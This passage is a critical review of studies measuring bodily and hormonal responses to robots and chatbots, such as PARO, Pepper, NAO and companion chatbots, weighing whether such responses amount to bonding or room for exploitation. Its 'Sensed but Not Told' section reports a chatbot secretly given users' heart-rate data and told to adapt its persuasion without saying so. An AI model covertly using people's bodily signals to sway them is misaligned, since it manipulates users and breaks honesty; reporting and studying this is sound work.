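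In the PARO study, researchers recruited 83 healthy adults with an average age of 25 and randomly assigned 63 to meet the robot and 20 to a control group that never saw it. They caused pain with a small heated plate on the forearm, first finding a temperature that each person felt as mildly painful (4 out of 10) and one that felt strongly painful (6 out of 10). Everyone then had three rounds of heat, with each temperature held for 50 seconds. The PARO group had the first round without the robot. In one of the later rounds they stroked it with their free hand, and in the other it sat nearby, moving and making noises, with the order of these two rounds varied.

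A ten-minute break separated the first round from the others. Half of the PARO group spent it with the robot, filling in a questionnaire about how it reacted to petting and to its name. The other half and the controls read an article about the astronomer Maria Mitchell. Participants gave saliva and rated their happiness four times: on arrival, after the first round, after the break and at the end. The PARO group stroked the robot during the last measurement.

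| Measure | PARO group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Strong pain, first round | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| Strong pain, later rounds | 4.1 with PARO nearby, 3.1 while stroking it | 4.3, then 4.8 |
| Happiness on arrival, after the break and at the end | 5.6, 6.3, 5.9 | 5.6, 5.2, 5.0 |
| Oxytocin on arrival, after the break and at the end (pg/mL) | 29.0, 26.6, 23.1 | 28.8, 28.4, 28.5 |

Stroking PARO reduced strong pain significantly more than having it nearby. Having it nearby may have had no effect, since the control group's pain fell at least as much in their second round, without any robot. Mild pain fell from 1.4 to 0.8 when people stroked PARO, but the "mild" heat caused so little pain that there was little room for improvement.

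The PARO group's oxytocin fell by about a fifth between arrival and the end, while the control group's barely changed. People with lower oxytocin at the end tended to be more eager to meet PARO again (a correlation of −0.46). The laboratory measured oxytocin in saliva samples, using an extraction step before the assay.

### Relief from stress as an explanation

Geva and colleagues suggest that people arrived tense because the laboratory was unfamiliar, and that this had raised their oxytocin. In their account, PARO then calmed one group while the controls stayed tense. They cite a meta-analysis in which a new laboratory setting seemed able to raise oxytocin. The account also fits Gnanadesikan's dog study, in which children's oxytocin fell whether they played with a dog or alone.

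More speculatively, the researchers also suggest that a fall in oxytocin might help people trust the robot, because people may see robots as outsiders and oxytocin can increase mistrust of outsiders. The link between low oxytocin and wanting to meet PARO again fits this explanation, but relaxed people liking the robot more would explain it equally well.

The stress explanation is plausible, but some of the data fit it poorly. Oxytocin did not change in either group between arrival and the end of the first round of painful heat. If oxytocin closely followed stress, the pain might have raised it, unless it was already high or rose too late for the second sample to show it.

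The third saliva sample is a bigger problem because half of the PARO group gave it before meeting the robot, after spending the break reading the same article as the controls. Geva and colleagues report a fall in oxytocin for the whole group without separating the two halves. If oxytocin also fell in the half that had only read the article, the robot can't have been the cause. The statistics for this sample also contain an error. The paper gives a t value of 0.75 for the difference between the PARO and control groups, with p below 0.001, but a t value that small corresponds to a p of about 0.46.

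The final sample is better evidence because everyone in the PARO group had touched the robot by then, and the reported t value of 2.14 does match a significant difference from the controls.

The correlation with wanting to meet PARO again is hard to interpret because it uses people's final oxytocin level, not how far it had fallen. In the PARO group, people who felt more able to communicate with the robot averaged 26.4 picograms of oxytocin per millilitre on arrival, compared with 31.6 for the rest. That difference is significant only in a one-sided test, but it raises the possibility that some people arrived with low oxytocin and were also more open to a robot seal.

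The experiment also had no ordinary soft toy for comparison. Geva and colleagues argue that the feel of the fur is unlikely to explain the pain relief, because touch dulls pain best near the painful spot and people stroked PARO with the other arm. That is a fair point about pain signals in the nerves, but stroking something soft might also calm people or distract them from the heat. The study gives reasonable evidence that contact with PARO changes the body, but it can't show that the change is a bonding response.

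### A soft robot in the hand and a bear that hugs

A Japanese experiment came closer to separating a robot's behaviour from its softness. Yim, Noguchi and Tanaka (2022), in *A wearable soft robot that can alleviate the pain and fear of the wearer*, built a furry device worn on the hand, with small airbags that inflate so that it seems to squeeze the wearer's hand. The researchers randomly gave people one of three versions: one that never moved, one that squeezed at random, and one that squeezed back when the wearer clenched it. Each of the 66 people in the analysis had painful heat applied to the other arm both with and without the device, in random order.

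Wearing it reduced pain by an average of 3.6 points on a 100-point scale. The three versions did not differ significantly, so a motionless furry object may work about as well as one that squeezes back. This makes simple explanations of PARO's pain relief more plausible, such as distraction or having something to hold.

Oxytocin tended to be lower with the device than without it, but only in people whose device squeezed back, and this difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.051). The direction matches the PARO result, and a broader test found that the device's effect on oxytocin depended on the version (p = 0.036). However, the difference approached significance in only one of the three groups, and the oxytocin test's results can vary by up to 20.9 per cent between runs, according to its manufacturer.

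Yim and colleagues found that cortisol fell between the start and end of the session, but they found no effect of the robot on it. Everyone spent part of the session with the robot and part without it, and watched ten minutes of relaxing video before each part. The video alone could have lowered their cortisol, though the researchers take the drop as a sign that the robot may relax people.

*The Potential of a Robot Presence in Close Relationship to Influence Human Responses* (Nakae, Bu-Omer et al., 2025) seems at first to contradict the PARO result. It tested Moffuly, a large robotic bear that hugs people. Nineteen adults received painful heat without the robot, talked with it for 30 minutes, and then received the heat again while it hugged them. They reported somewhat less pain the second time. Their blood also contained more oxytocin after the second round of heat than after the first,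 a difference of about half a standard deviation (d = 0.49, p = 0.008).

The heat without the robot always came first, so the main comparison can't separate the effect of the hug from the effect of time, or of having already been through the heat once. The researchers call this a crossover design and describe the order of the sessions as counterbalanced, but they varied only how the session ended. People chatted with Moffuly for another half-hour on one day and sat quietly on the other.

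Oxytocin dropped sharply after the first round of heat (d = 0.96). It recovered slightly after the chat but was still significantly below its starting level, and it hardly changed during the hug. So it was "higher with the robot" only compared with the earlier dip. The two endings are a fairer test because the researchers did vary their order, and there they found no significant hormone changes with or without the extra chat.

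The results don't support the abstract's claim that the robot also lowered cortisol and growth hormone. Growth hormone was higher after the heat with the robot than without it, and cortisol did not differ significantly (p = 0.74).

It is also unclear whether participants were responding to the robot. A hidden human operator of the opposite sex spoke through Moffuly during the half-hour chat and asked prepared questions, such as when the participant had last cried. Any closeness participants felt could have come from talking to a person about their lives.

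None of the three pain studies shows oxytocin rising above its starting level while someone holds a robot or is held by one. The pain results are more consistent. Pain fell in all three studies, though the effect was small with the hand-held device, and the cause is uncertain in Nakae's study because the conditions came in a fixed order.

### A robot that breathes quickly

Heart rate responds within seconds, and researchers can measure it far more reliably than oxytocin. Zachary Witkower and colleagues used heart rate to test a single cue, the feeling of another creature breathing. *Scientists show humans can "catch" fear from a breathing robot* (Dolan, 2026) describes their experiment. The researchers built a plush robot about the size of a small cat, with a motorised ribcage, and asked 103 students in Canada to hold it against their chests. The students watched a dull video of a snail and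 then a frightening scene from *The Shining*.

The researchers randomly assigned each student to hold a robot that stayed still, one that breathed calmly at about 14 breaths a minute, or one that breathed calmly at first and then sped up to 30 breaths a minute during the frightening scene. Heart rate rose substantially in students holding the fast-breathing robot. It rose significantly less in those holding the still robot, and did not rise significantly in those holding the calm one.

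This study gives stronger evidence than the PARO study that a robot's behaviour can change the body, because its robots were equally soft and differed only in how they moved. Witkower goes further, saying that the calm robot reduced heart rate. The results Dolan reports support this less clearly, since they include no significant difference between the calm and still robots.

In questionnaires afterwards, the students' ratings of their own fear did not generally differ between the groups, although those who had held the fast-breathing robot reported less positive emotion. The questionnaires may have come too late, after heart rates had settled, or the robot may have affected the students' bodies without their noticing much. The second possibility would matter for exploitation, because users can't easily object to an influence they haven't noticed. But a faster heartbeat during a horror film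 is a sign of arousal and doesn't suggest that the students had bonded with the robot.

### Pepper and the cost of talking nonsense

Pepper is a commercial humanoid robot that can gesture and hold a conversation. *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior in social human-robot interaction* (Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues, July 2026) reports on people's oxytocin levels when Pepper behaved badly.

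Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* describes an experiment in which fifty healthy men each spent about two and a half hours in the laboratory. Half met an expressive Pepper that made eye contact, nodded, gestured and murmured "uh-huh" while listening, and the other half met a motionless one with the same script. A hidden operator controlled both.

Each man interacted with Pepper three times, starting with four minutes of small talk about subjects such as travel or music. He then imagined being stranded on a desert island and chose the most useful of three items, and Pepper argued for one he had rejected. Next he ranked five paintings, listened to Pepper's criticism and could change his ranking. Pepper made sense in the first two interactions, but in the third it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks, defended its choices with bad logic and asked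 the man to repeat himself.

The researchers measured how often the men changed their decisions to match Pepper's advice. Humanoid.guide's *Pepper robot trust study finds social gestures can backfire* reports an influence score of 0.25 while the robot was reliable and 0.10 after the errors. The men also answered questions about trust, gave three saliva samples and wore a forehead sensor that tracked oxygen levels in the front of the brain.

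With both versions of the robot, oxytocin rose during the errors and trust fell, but the relationship between these changes differed. Men with higher oxytocin during the expressive robot's errors trusted it less and followed its advice less often. In Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues' *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (2026), four of the researchers interpret this as oxytocin rising with suspicion rather than affection.

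They also describe how the expressive robot's errors may have reduced its influence. When it made errors, activity rose in two areas at the front of the brain, one that monitors broken expectations and one that helps people work out what others intend. The two areas also became more closely coordinated. Closer coordination predicted higher oxytocin, which predicted lower trust, which predicted less influence. The researchers did not find this sequence with the motionless robot. They suggest that people treated its mistakes as a malfunction but the expressive robot's as rudeness.

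The two universities' accounts differ on how much expressiveness affected trust. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports that trust fell faster and further with the expressive robot. Drexel University reports that trust fell sharply with both robots, and that the difference was in whether lost trust affected the men's decisions. Humanoid.guide similarly reports that trust predicted later behaviour only with the expressive robot. If that holds up, it is relevant to the third step towards exploitation, in which a bond changes what the user does. People's feelings about an expressive machine might guide their choices more than their feelings about a plain one, and an operator whose robot made no obvious mistakes could benefit from that.

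### How far the Pepper result can be trusted

The errors always came in the third interaction, when the men had been talking to a robot for a long time with a sensor on their foreheads and may have been tired or bored. Oxytocin rose with both versions of the robot, so the length of the session could account for some of the rise. Topoglu and colleagues ran additional analyses with a counterbalanced order and better separation in time, and describe the support from these as "small, directionally consistent". This makes the finding more credible but doesn't suggest a large effect.

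Order can matter in experiments of this kind. For his doctoral dissertation, *Multimodal neurocognitive and neurohormonal assessment of human behavior during naturalistic human-robot interactions*, Topoglu (2026) also had people work with a robot over four consecutive days. Those who started with an error-prone robot reported more rapport when they switched to a reliable one.

The evidence linking oxytocin to distrust comes from the half of the men who met the expressive robot. With 25 people, a simple correlation needs to be about 0.4 to reach significance, so small studies tend to detect a link only when they overestimate it. The sequence from brain to hormone to behaviour came from exploratory analyses, in which researchers look for patterns they had not set out to test. All the participants were young men, and the study used only one type of robot.

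Even if the link is real, its causal direction is unclear. Oxytocin might make people more alert to the robot's rudeness, or the rudeness might irritate them and raise oxytocin as a by-product. Topoglu favours the first interpretation and describes oxytocin as a signal of "social salience", which marks both good and bad social events as important.

The idea that oxytocin rises during important social events fits Pepper better than PARO. A first meeting with a furry robot seal that seeks eye contact and responds to petting is surely an important social event, yet oxytocin fell. Stress explains both results more simply, since the seal was soothing and the faulty Pepper was irritating. Either way, a rise in oxytocin is a poor indicator that someone is growing fond of a robot. A company that tuned its robot to raise users' oxytocin might make it irritating, for example by having it interrupt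 them.

### Giving people oxytocin and measuring it

With Pepper, higher oxytocin went with less trust and compliance, but an earlier experiment seems to suggest the opposite. In 2017 Ewart de Visser, who later worked on the Pepper study, and his colleagues gave people oxytocin by nasal spray and measured their trust in automated agents. *Our Robots, Our Team*, a study of human-robot teams, summarises earlier work as showing that oxytocin increases trust in such agents and compliance with them.

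The two findings can both be true because the studies tested different things. In a spray experiment, researchers randomly give people extra oxytocin or a placebo, so a later difference in trust is probably due to the hormone. In the Pepper study, researchers measured how people's own oxytocin changed when a robot let them down. They controlled the robot's behaviour but not the hormone, so they can't tell whether the hormone affected trust.

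Measuring a substance in the body and giving it to people can lead to different conclusions about what it does. People take more painkillers on days when they are in more pain, so a study that only measured painkillers in the blood would find higher levels on more painful days, even though a randomized trial would find that they relieve pain. Similarly, the body might release oxytocin when a social encounter goes wrong, perhaps to help repair it, even though extra oxytocin makes people more trusting.

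Earlier research on people had suggested that the two approaches agreed. *Oxytocin and the Biopsychology of Performance in Team Sports*, from 2012, describes an experiment by Kosfeld and colleagues in which a single dose of nasal oxytocin substantially increased trust in a game played for real money. It also describes studies by Zak and colleagues in which participants' blood oxytocin rose when another person showed trust in them, and those with higher levels were more likely to reciprocate. If both findings held for machines, a robot that seemed to trust its user could raise the user's oxytocin, which would make the user trust the robot more.

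The evidence from nasal sprays has since become less certain. Charlotte Kroll and colleagues found no meaningful effect of oxytocin on trusting behaviour in a registered report, a study whose plan reviewers approve before the researchers see any results. But *Oxytocin increases trust in humans with a low disposition to trust*, a preregistered study of 359 people selected because they were not very trusting, reports robust evidence that oxytocin increased their trust. Oxytocin may therefore increase trust in wary people and do little for everyone else, in which case an average across all participants could easily hide the effect.

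For the nasal spray findings to apply to exploitation, a robot's behaviour would have to raise oxytocin in the user's brain enough to affect trust, and none of these experiments shows that. Researchers could test what the hormone does in the Pepper study by giving people oxytocin or a placebo before the robot starts making errors. Those given oxytocin should lose trust faster if it makes people more alert to rudeness, or keep taking Pepper's advice for longer than they should if it makes them more forgiving.

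## NAO: how the body reacts to a robot's eye contact

NAO is a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall, with lights for eyes and a face that only roughly resembles a person's. Researchers at Tampere University in Finland have used it to study how people's bodies react when a robot looks at them. They measure responses in the skin, facial muscles and heart. These occur within seconds, so the researchers can repeat the same look many times and compare the robot with a live person. Adults' skin and faces react to NAO's gaze much as they do to a person's, though usually less strongly. These results are more consistent than the hormone findings, but people react this way to strangers too, so the reactions are poor evidence of a bond.

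### Three seconds at a time

In *Making eye contact with a robot*, Kiilavuori, Sariola and colleagues (2021) seated people in front of a window that switched between opaque and clear. Either NAO or a person of the participant's gender sat behind it. The window cleared for three seconds at a time and showed the partner either facing the participant or with their head turned 65 degrees to one side. The 42 adults in the analysis saw each partner ten times in each position, and half began with the robot.

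Before the trials, NAO stood up, said hello, gestured and turned its head to follow the participant. An experimenter then asked it to adjust its gaze, and a hidden assistant pressed a key so that it seemed to comply. The human partner was only introduced by name.

The researchers measured skin conductance, heart rate, and the activity of two facial muscles. Skin conductance rises with sweating and indicates arousal, whether pleasant or unpleasant. The heart slows briefly when something catches a person's attention. Electrodes on the face recorded the cheek muscle used to smile and the brow muscle used to frown. More activity in the cheek and less in the brow usually accompany positive feelings.

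Skin conductance rose by an average of 0.31 microsiemens when NAO faced the participant and by 0.23 when it looked away. With the human partner, it rose by 0.48 and 0.25, so the person's gaze made nearly three times as much difference as the robot's. The smile muscle also responded more when either partner made eye contact than when they looked away, and the person's gaze again had the larger effect.

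The brow relaxed more during eye contact, and the heart slowed by 1.5 beats per minute, compared with 1.0 when the partner looked away. For these two measures, Kiilavuori and colleagues report the effect of gaze only for the human and robot partners combined. The effect did not differ significantly between the two partners, and the researchers concluded that the robot's gaze had influenced all four measures. That conclusion is less certain for the brow and the heart, because a strong response to the person could have produced much of the combined result.

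Participants found it more pleasant when NAO looked at them than when it looked away (6.6 against 5.4 on a nine-point scale). They did not feel more aroused, even though their skin conductance had risen. Their physical responses did not correlate significantly with how humanlike, lively, likeable or intelligent they thought the robot was, although a modest correlation could easily go undetected in a sample of 42.

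One weakness is that the human partner and NAO both looked away by turning their heads, so participants saw the partner's full face only during eye contact. Earlier studies in which people moved only their eyes produced similar physical responses, so the visible face probably doesn't explain the results for the human partner, but it could explain some of the response to NAO.

### A larger repeat, and watching others make eye contact

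In *Spectator to a Meeting of Minds*, Linnunsalo and Hietanen (2026) repeated the eye-contact test with 110 new participants who faced a person and 113 who faced NAO. The table compares their results with the earlier ones. Each effect size is the average difference between a participant's responses to direct and averted gaze, divided by the standard deviation of that difference across participants. If the differences follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.40 means that about 66 people in 100 respond more to direct gaze, and an effect of 1.02 means about 85 do.

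| Measure | Person, 2021 | NAO, 2021 | Person, 2026 | NAO, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin conductance | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Smile muscle | 1.02 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Brow muscle | combined result only | combined result only | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Slowing of the heart | combined result only | combined result only | not significant | not significant |

NAO's gaze again affected the skin and the smile muscle, though less than in 2021. This time the researchers also found an effect on the brow, but only with the robot. They found no effect on the heart with either partner, and suggest that participants had grown used to the partner after watching it in 24 trials of another task. That is plausible, because even the person's gaze had no significant effect on the heart, but the evidence about the heart is still weaker than the evidence about the skin and face.

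In that other task, one group of participants watched two people sit facing each other and sometimes make eye contact, and the other group watched a person and NAO do the same. The researchers asked both groups to consider how one human partner might be feeling.

When two people's eyes met, observers' skin conductance rose more than when one or both looked away, but their facial muscles did not respond differently. When a person and NAO made eye contact, observers' skin conductance did not differ, but their smile muscles became more active and their brows relaxed. Their hearts also slowed less than when the person and robot did not look at each other.

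Linnunsalo and Hietanen suggest that a silent stare between two people is ambiguous and might seem tense, while a person looking at a robot is easier to read as friendly. They had not predicted this pattern, so the explanation needs a separate test. The skin results, which are simpler to interpret, showed that people's arousal increased when NAO looked at them, but not when they watched it look at someone else.

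### The feeling of being watched

The Tampere researchers think the skin responds to the experience of being watched, not just to the sight of eyes. Chen, Helminen and colleagues (2024) tested this with human partners only, in *Autonomic and facial electromyographic responses to watching eyes*. Participants saw the same person in three situations. In one, the two could see each other through a clear window. In another, the experimenter told participants that a one-way window hid them from the person, but it was really a transparent plastic sheet. In the third, participants saw the person in a recorded video.

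Among the 25 people in the analysis, direct gaze raised skin conductance significantly more than averted gaze only when participants believed that the person could see them. The effect size was 0.56 in that condition, 0.35 with the supposed one-way window and slightly below zero with the video. Eye-tracking glasses showed that participants looked at the face for about the same time in all three conditions, so differences in looking time did not explain the result.

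The comparison between the two live situations is the most useful because the participant saw the same thing in both and only the belief changed. The effect was smaller in this comparison, and the sample was too small to show whether the remaining effect was real. An earlier experiment by Myllyneva and Hietanen, which Kiilavuori and colleagues cite, also found that skin and heart responses depended on this belief, which makes the explanation more convincing.

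The smile muscle's response to direct gaze seemed to depend less on being watched. It did not differ significantly between the three situations, although the average response to the video showed no effect of direct gaze. Chen and colleagues suggest that the smile is an automatic friendly signal rather than a sign of emotion, since it can occur without a rise in arousal.

The Tampere group used the one-way window trick with NAO in 2022. Linnunsalo, Küster and colleagues (2023) report in *Psychophysiological responses to eye contact with a humanoid robot* that people responded less to the robot when they believed it could not see them. They then tested whether it mattered if the robot seemed to act on its own. They randomly assigned 68 adults to one of two introductions. In the first, NAO stood up, greeted the participant and followed them with its gaze. In the second, it stood motionless on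 a metal support with its charging cable showing, and the participant turned its head using a keyboard.

After both introductions, direct gaze produced a larger response in the smile muscle and a larger N170, an electrical brain response to faces that peaks about 160 milliseconds after the face appears. The frontal P300, a later brain response linked to attention, was larger for direct gaze only in people who had met the seemingly independent robot. So a face turned towards someone may be enough to trigger the quickest reactions, while later ones depend on what the person believes about the robot.

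Hietanen, who directed the 2021 project, says in Tampere University's *study predicts smooth interaction between humans and robots* that people treat NAO "as if it had a mind which looked at us". But participants might have reacted because they thought NAO could register their presence, as someone might react to a security camera swivelling towards them. That would have been a reasonable belief, since NAO can detect faces and they had just seen it follow their movements. Putting such a camera behind the same window would help to show whether people respond this way only when they treat the machine as having a mind.

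### Infants, a robot and a vase

Babies don't know that people are supposed to treat a humanoid robot socially, so their reactions to one can't come from that knowledge. In *Infants' psychophysiological responses to eye contact with a human and with a humanoid robot*, Linnunsalo, Yrttiaho and colleagues (2024) showed 114 infants aged six to eight months a live person, NAO and a vase. The person and the robot either faced the infant or looked away, and the researchers turned the vase in a similar way.

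*Robots' eye contact elicits human-like responses in infants* (Dolan, 2024) reports that the infants' smile muscle was more active when the person or the robot made eye contact, and their brow muscle was more active when either looked away. Turning the vase had no such effect.

The other measures did not match the adult results. The infants' hearts slowed more when the person or robot looked away, the opposite of the adult pattern in 2021. The researchers suggest that infants this age take more interest in where someone else is looking because they are learning to follow other people's gaze. Skin conductance did not differ by gaze direction or between the person, the robot and the vase, so although the infants' smile muscles responded, the experiment provides no evidence that eye contact aroused them.

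The vase was a weak control because it had no eyes. Linnunsalo acknowledged to Dolan that the infants might have responded mainly to NAO's eyes, regardless of its humanlike behaviour. Unlike the vase, NAO had also greeted the infants and moved about beforehand. A vase with eyes or a robot that the infants had never seen move would have been a better comparison.

Reacting to a robot's eyes is also different from learning from where they look. In *The understanding of congruent and incongruent referential gaze in 17-month-old infants*, infants watched videos of a person or a humanoid robot called Robovie looking towards an object or away from it before acting on it. The person's and the robot's initial eye contact held the infants' attention equally well. But the infants looked at the object sooner when the person acted, especially if the person had looked at it first. They made less use of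 Robovie's gaze to anticipate what would happen.

### Why these responses are not a bond

In the 2021 experiment, the human partner was a stranger the participant had barely greeted, yet eye contact with this person produced the largest skin and smile responses in the study. Since people respond this way to strangers, similar responses to a robot can't show that a person has bonded with it.

Skin conductance also rises when people are alarmed, the heart slows in response to many kinds of important events, and people smile at strangers out of politeness. The experiments establish the first of the four steps to exploitation, that a cue from the machine changes the body, more firmly than the hormone studies do, but they don't establish the second, that the change is part of bonding. The researchers didn't measure oxytocin, so the results can't show whether a robot's gaze raises it, as a dog's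 gaze may in some owners.

Eye contact could still help a bond form. Kiilavuori and colleagues recommend designing robots that can make eye contact, because it might make interactions more pleasant. LOVOT can already meet its owner's gaze. But the skin's response weakened during the 2021 experiment, after only a few minutes' exposure to each partner. A companion robot's gaze might lose much of its effect within days. Researchers could check this by measuring owners' responses over several months.

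### Gaze and honesty

A look from a robot might influence what people do even without a bond. Schellen, Bossi and Wykowska (2021), in *Robot Gaze Behavior Affects Honesty in Human-Robot Interaction*, tested this with iCub, a humanoid robot that participants saw on a laptop screen. The robot tried to repeat a sequence of colours, and after each attempt the participant told it whether it had been right. A truthful answer earned five cents. A lie earned 15 cents, or cost 15 if the participant was "caught", which happened at random a third of the time. On average, lying therefore paid the same as telling the truth:

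(2/3 × 15) − (1/3 × 15) = 5 cents

After each answer, the robot looked either up at the participant or to the side. The 30 people in the analysis told the truth 73 per cent of the time. After a lie, they were more likely to be honest on the next turn if the robot had looked at them (p = 0.025). Its gaze made no significant difference after a truthful answer (p = 0.41).

Schellen and colleagues programmed iCub to look up after two-thirds of lies and one-third of truthful answers. They describe this gaze as uninformative because it did not reveal whether the participant had been caught, but over 100 turns, participants could have noticed that the robot tended to look up when they lied. Asked why it did so, 23 of the original 33 said it was expressing doubt or suspicion. They may have become more honest because they thought the robot had noticed the lie, and a warning light that came on after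 most lies might have worked as well.

The experiment also doesn't connect the change in behaviour to a change in the body. Neither heart rate nor skin conductance differed significantly between lies and truthful answers, and the researchers report no test of whether the robot's gaze affected either. Only 17 participants believed they were watching iCub live, and they were no more honest overall than the others.

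The researchers suggest the finding matters for robots in shops and hotels, where some customers will try to cheat. If a well-timed look from the robot stopped a customer from cheating, the robot's owner would benefit, but the customer would not have been exploited.

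## Text and voice chatbots: what has been measured in hormones, heart and brain

A text chatbot offers no touch or eye contact, so it lacks most of the cues in the robot experiments. Popular accounts still claim that it has the same chemical effects. *The Science of Why We Form Bonds with AI* (2025), a blog post written in the voice of a chatbot, describes a "neurochemical loop" in which feeling understood releases oxytocin. An article in the magazine Psychotherapy Networker claims that the brain's bonding systems can respond to AI just as they do to people, if the AI feels emotionally real. In the gadget magazine Stuff, a clinical psychologist supports a similar worry with research on oxytocin and touch, although a chatbot on a screen can't touch anyone.

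Nobody seems to have tested the claim about oxytocin. Searches of PubMed, preprints, news and the wider web in early December 2026 found no study that measured the hormone in people using a text or voice chatbot. Researchers have measured cortisol, heart rate and brain activity in people interacting with chatbots or virtual characters, but few of these studies were designed to detect a bond.

### Heart rate during a conversation

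*Physiologically Stressful, Socially Connecting* (Proctor, Birmingham and colleagues, 2026) compared human conversation, chatbot conversation and a control condition in a randomised study of 297 people. Heart rate variability, which tends to fall under strain or effort, decreased in both kinds of conversation. Talking to a person did more to reduce loneliness and increase feelings of connection. The researchers suggest that conversation is physically demanding in the short term, and that people benefit more from it when they talk to other people.

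The drop in heart rate variability may have little to do with social contact. Speaking changes a person's breathing, which alters the timing of the heartbeat, and composing a reply takes effort whoever will read it. The conference abstract gives no effect sizes, so it is unclear whether the drop was equal in the two conversations. But heart rate variability fell in both while the social benefits differed, so it is a poor measure of connection.

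Smaller studies don't agree on the direction of the change. In *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (2025), 12 peer supporters used a chat system in which a language model suggested messages. Once the chat began, heart rate variability rose in seven of them and heart rate fell in nine. *MEM-STRESS* (2026) followed 30 people who wore a sensor ring and talked to a stress-management chatbot. Their hearts beat more slowly during the conversations, but people usually sit down to chat, which slows the heart. The researchers did not attribute the change to the chatbot because they had no control group for heart rate and had not adjusted for physical activity.

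*Empathetic Conversational Agents* (2025) has a more useful comparison, between an empathetic and a neutral version of a talking digital human. Almost all measures of heart rate variability differed between the two versions, and skin conductance rose faster with the empathetic one. This suggests that an agent's manner can affect users' bodies even when the agent is only on a screen. The researchers think the skin response may reflect enjoyment, but it could equally reflect unease.

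### Bad news from a supposed AI doctor

One fairly large study has measured cortisol. *Perceptions of simulated artificial intelligence in medical consultations* (Mayer, Swysen and colleagues, 2026) gave 163 healthy people simulated bad news about their health. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a doctor in the room, a doctor on a video call, a supposed AI doctor that communicated by text, or a supposed AI doctor with a virtual body. A human secretly controlled both "AI" doctors.

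Participants reported less stress with the AI versions than with the human doctors, an average of 52.1 against 63.5 (p = 0.004), although the researchers had expected the AI versions to be more stressful. Cortisol fell over time in every group, but faster in the two AI groups combined than in the two human groups combined (p = 0.009).

The evidence about text chat alone is weaker. Cortisol did not fall significantly faster with the text chatbot than with the doctor in the room (p = 0.17). It fell significantly faster with the virtual doctor (p = 0.046), but not after the researchers adjusted for factors such as age, sex and caffeine (p = 0.107).

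Mayer and colleagues suggest that people may have felt less judged by a machine. Participants may also have taken it less seriously. Those who found the situation more credible generally reported more stress, and average credibility was lowest in the virtual doctor group, although the groups did not differ significantly. No group exchanged text messages with a doctor they believed to be human, so the study can't fully separate the effect of believing the doctor was an AI from the effect of the format.

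Either way, the lower stress is poor evidence of a bond, because someone can be relieved not to face a doctor without being comforted by the chatbot.

### When the chatbot receives the user's heart rate

A chatbot can also use information from a person's body without forming a bond with them. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people wear a virtual-reality headset that recorded their heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four spoken conversations with a chatbot that argued against an opinion they held. In half of these, the software sent the measurements to the chatbot with instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without mentioning the data. Participants learned about this only halfway through the session.

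In the first two conversations, people rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the measurements and 2.33 when it did not (p = 0.003). Over the whole session, opinions moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the measurements and 12 of 46 without them. The chatbot also asked fewer questions when it had the measurements.

The instruction to adapt, rather than the bodily data, could have made the chatbot more persuasive, because the chatbot received either both or neither. In a preliminary test, judges rarely noticed emotional adaptation when the chatbot had the instruction but no data, which suggests that it needed some data to adapt. But the data may not have needed to be accurate. Giving the chatbot another person's heart rate, with the same instruction, would test whether the user's own body mattered.

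If it did, a company could use a smartwatch to time a sales pitch to customers who feel no attachment to the product. That would exploit their bodily signals, but not a bond.

### Romantic feelings in the brain

*Brain scans shed light on why women develop romantic feelings* (Hedrih, 2026) describes two experiments by Siyu Jin and colleagues in China. In the first, 117 female students met a male virtual character who played an empathetic former friend. The researchers varied how attractive he looked and whether he used a language model to hold a conversation or just presented text to read. Romantic interest was strongest when he was both attractive and responsive. When he was unattractive, the quality of the conversation made no difference.

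In the second experiment, researchers recorded the brain activity of 42 female students as they recalled memories of their boyfriends and of attractive virtual characters. Hedrih reports that highly responsive characters produced patterns very similar to those of real romantic love.

Jin and colleagues are more restrained in their abstract. They report that responsiveness increased activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and self-control, and in other areas, including some that process touch and vision. Activity fell in the supramarginal gyrus, which helps people distinguish their own emotions from those of others. None of these areas is among the brain's main reward regions, where one might first look for signs of love.

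The researchers suspect that activity in the supramarginal gyrus fell because the students were projecting their own feelings onto the character. But that region is also involved in language and attention, so the fall could have other causes. The students were also remembering the characters instead of talking to them, and a short scripted encounter leaves very different memories from a relationship with a boyfriend.

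In another brain study, *Agency Perception and Brain Synchrony* (2024), people played virtual tennis against a person and against an AI opponent. The medial prefrontal cortex, which helps people think about what others intend, was more active when they played the person. A tennis opponent doesn't offer comfort or listen to secrets, so a companion chatbot might produce a different result.

### A mother's voice and a mother's messages

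*Instant messages vs. speech* (Seltzer, Prososki and colleagues, 2011), an experiment from before modern chatbots, gives a reason to treat voice and text separately. The researchers recruited 68 girls aged between seven and a half and 12. Each girl took a children's version of the standard laboratory stress test, which involves giving a speech and doing mental arithmetic. The researchers then randomly assigned the girls to four groups of 17. For 15 minutes, one group was with their mothers and could touch them, one spoke to their mothers by phone, one exchanged instant messages with their mothers, and one rested alone. The researchers asked the mothers in the first three groups to be as supportive as possible.

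They compared hormone levels at the start with levels 30 minutes after the stressful task. Cortisol had fallen in the girls who saw or phoned their mothers, but had risen in those who messaged them, by about as much as in those who were alone. Urinary oxytocin was highest after contact in person or by phone, with no significant difference between the two. After messaging, it was significantly lower than after either, and no different from the level in girls who had rested alone.

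In these girls, higher oxytocin accompanied relief from stress, and those with the most cortisol had the least oxytocin. This is hard to reconcile with the simple stress explanation for the PARO and Pepper results. Oxytocin may respond differently to a parent's comfort than to a strange laboratory or an irritating robot, which is another reason not to assume that a chatbot would raise it.

The sample was small. The statistics imply that 54 girls were in the cortisol analysis and 55 in the oxytocin analysis. The paper lists reasons for excluding participants, such as adoption or a history of abuse, but not how many girls the researchers excluded for each.

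Seltzer and colleagues conclude that the sound of the voice mattered more than the words. The message logs give this some support, since most mothers wrote kind things, such as saying they were sure their daughter had done well. But the researchers acknowledge that girls of this age may not have been used to messaging their parents, especially when upset. Many mothers also typed much more slowly than their daughters, so the girls may have become frustrated while waiting for comfort.

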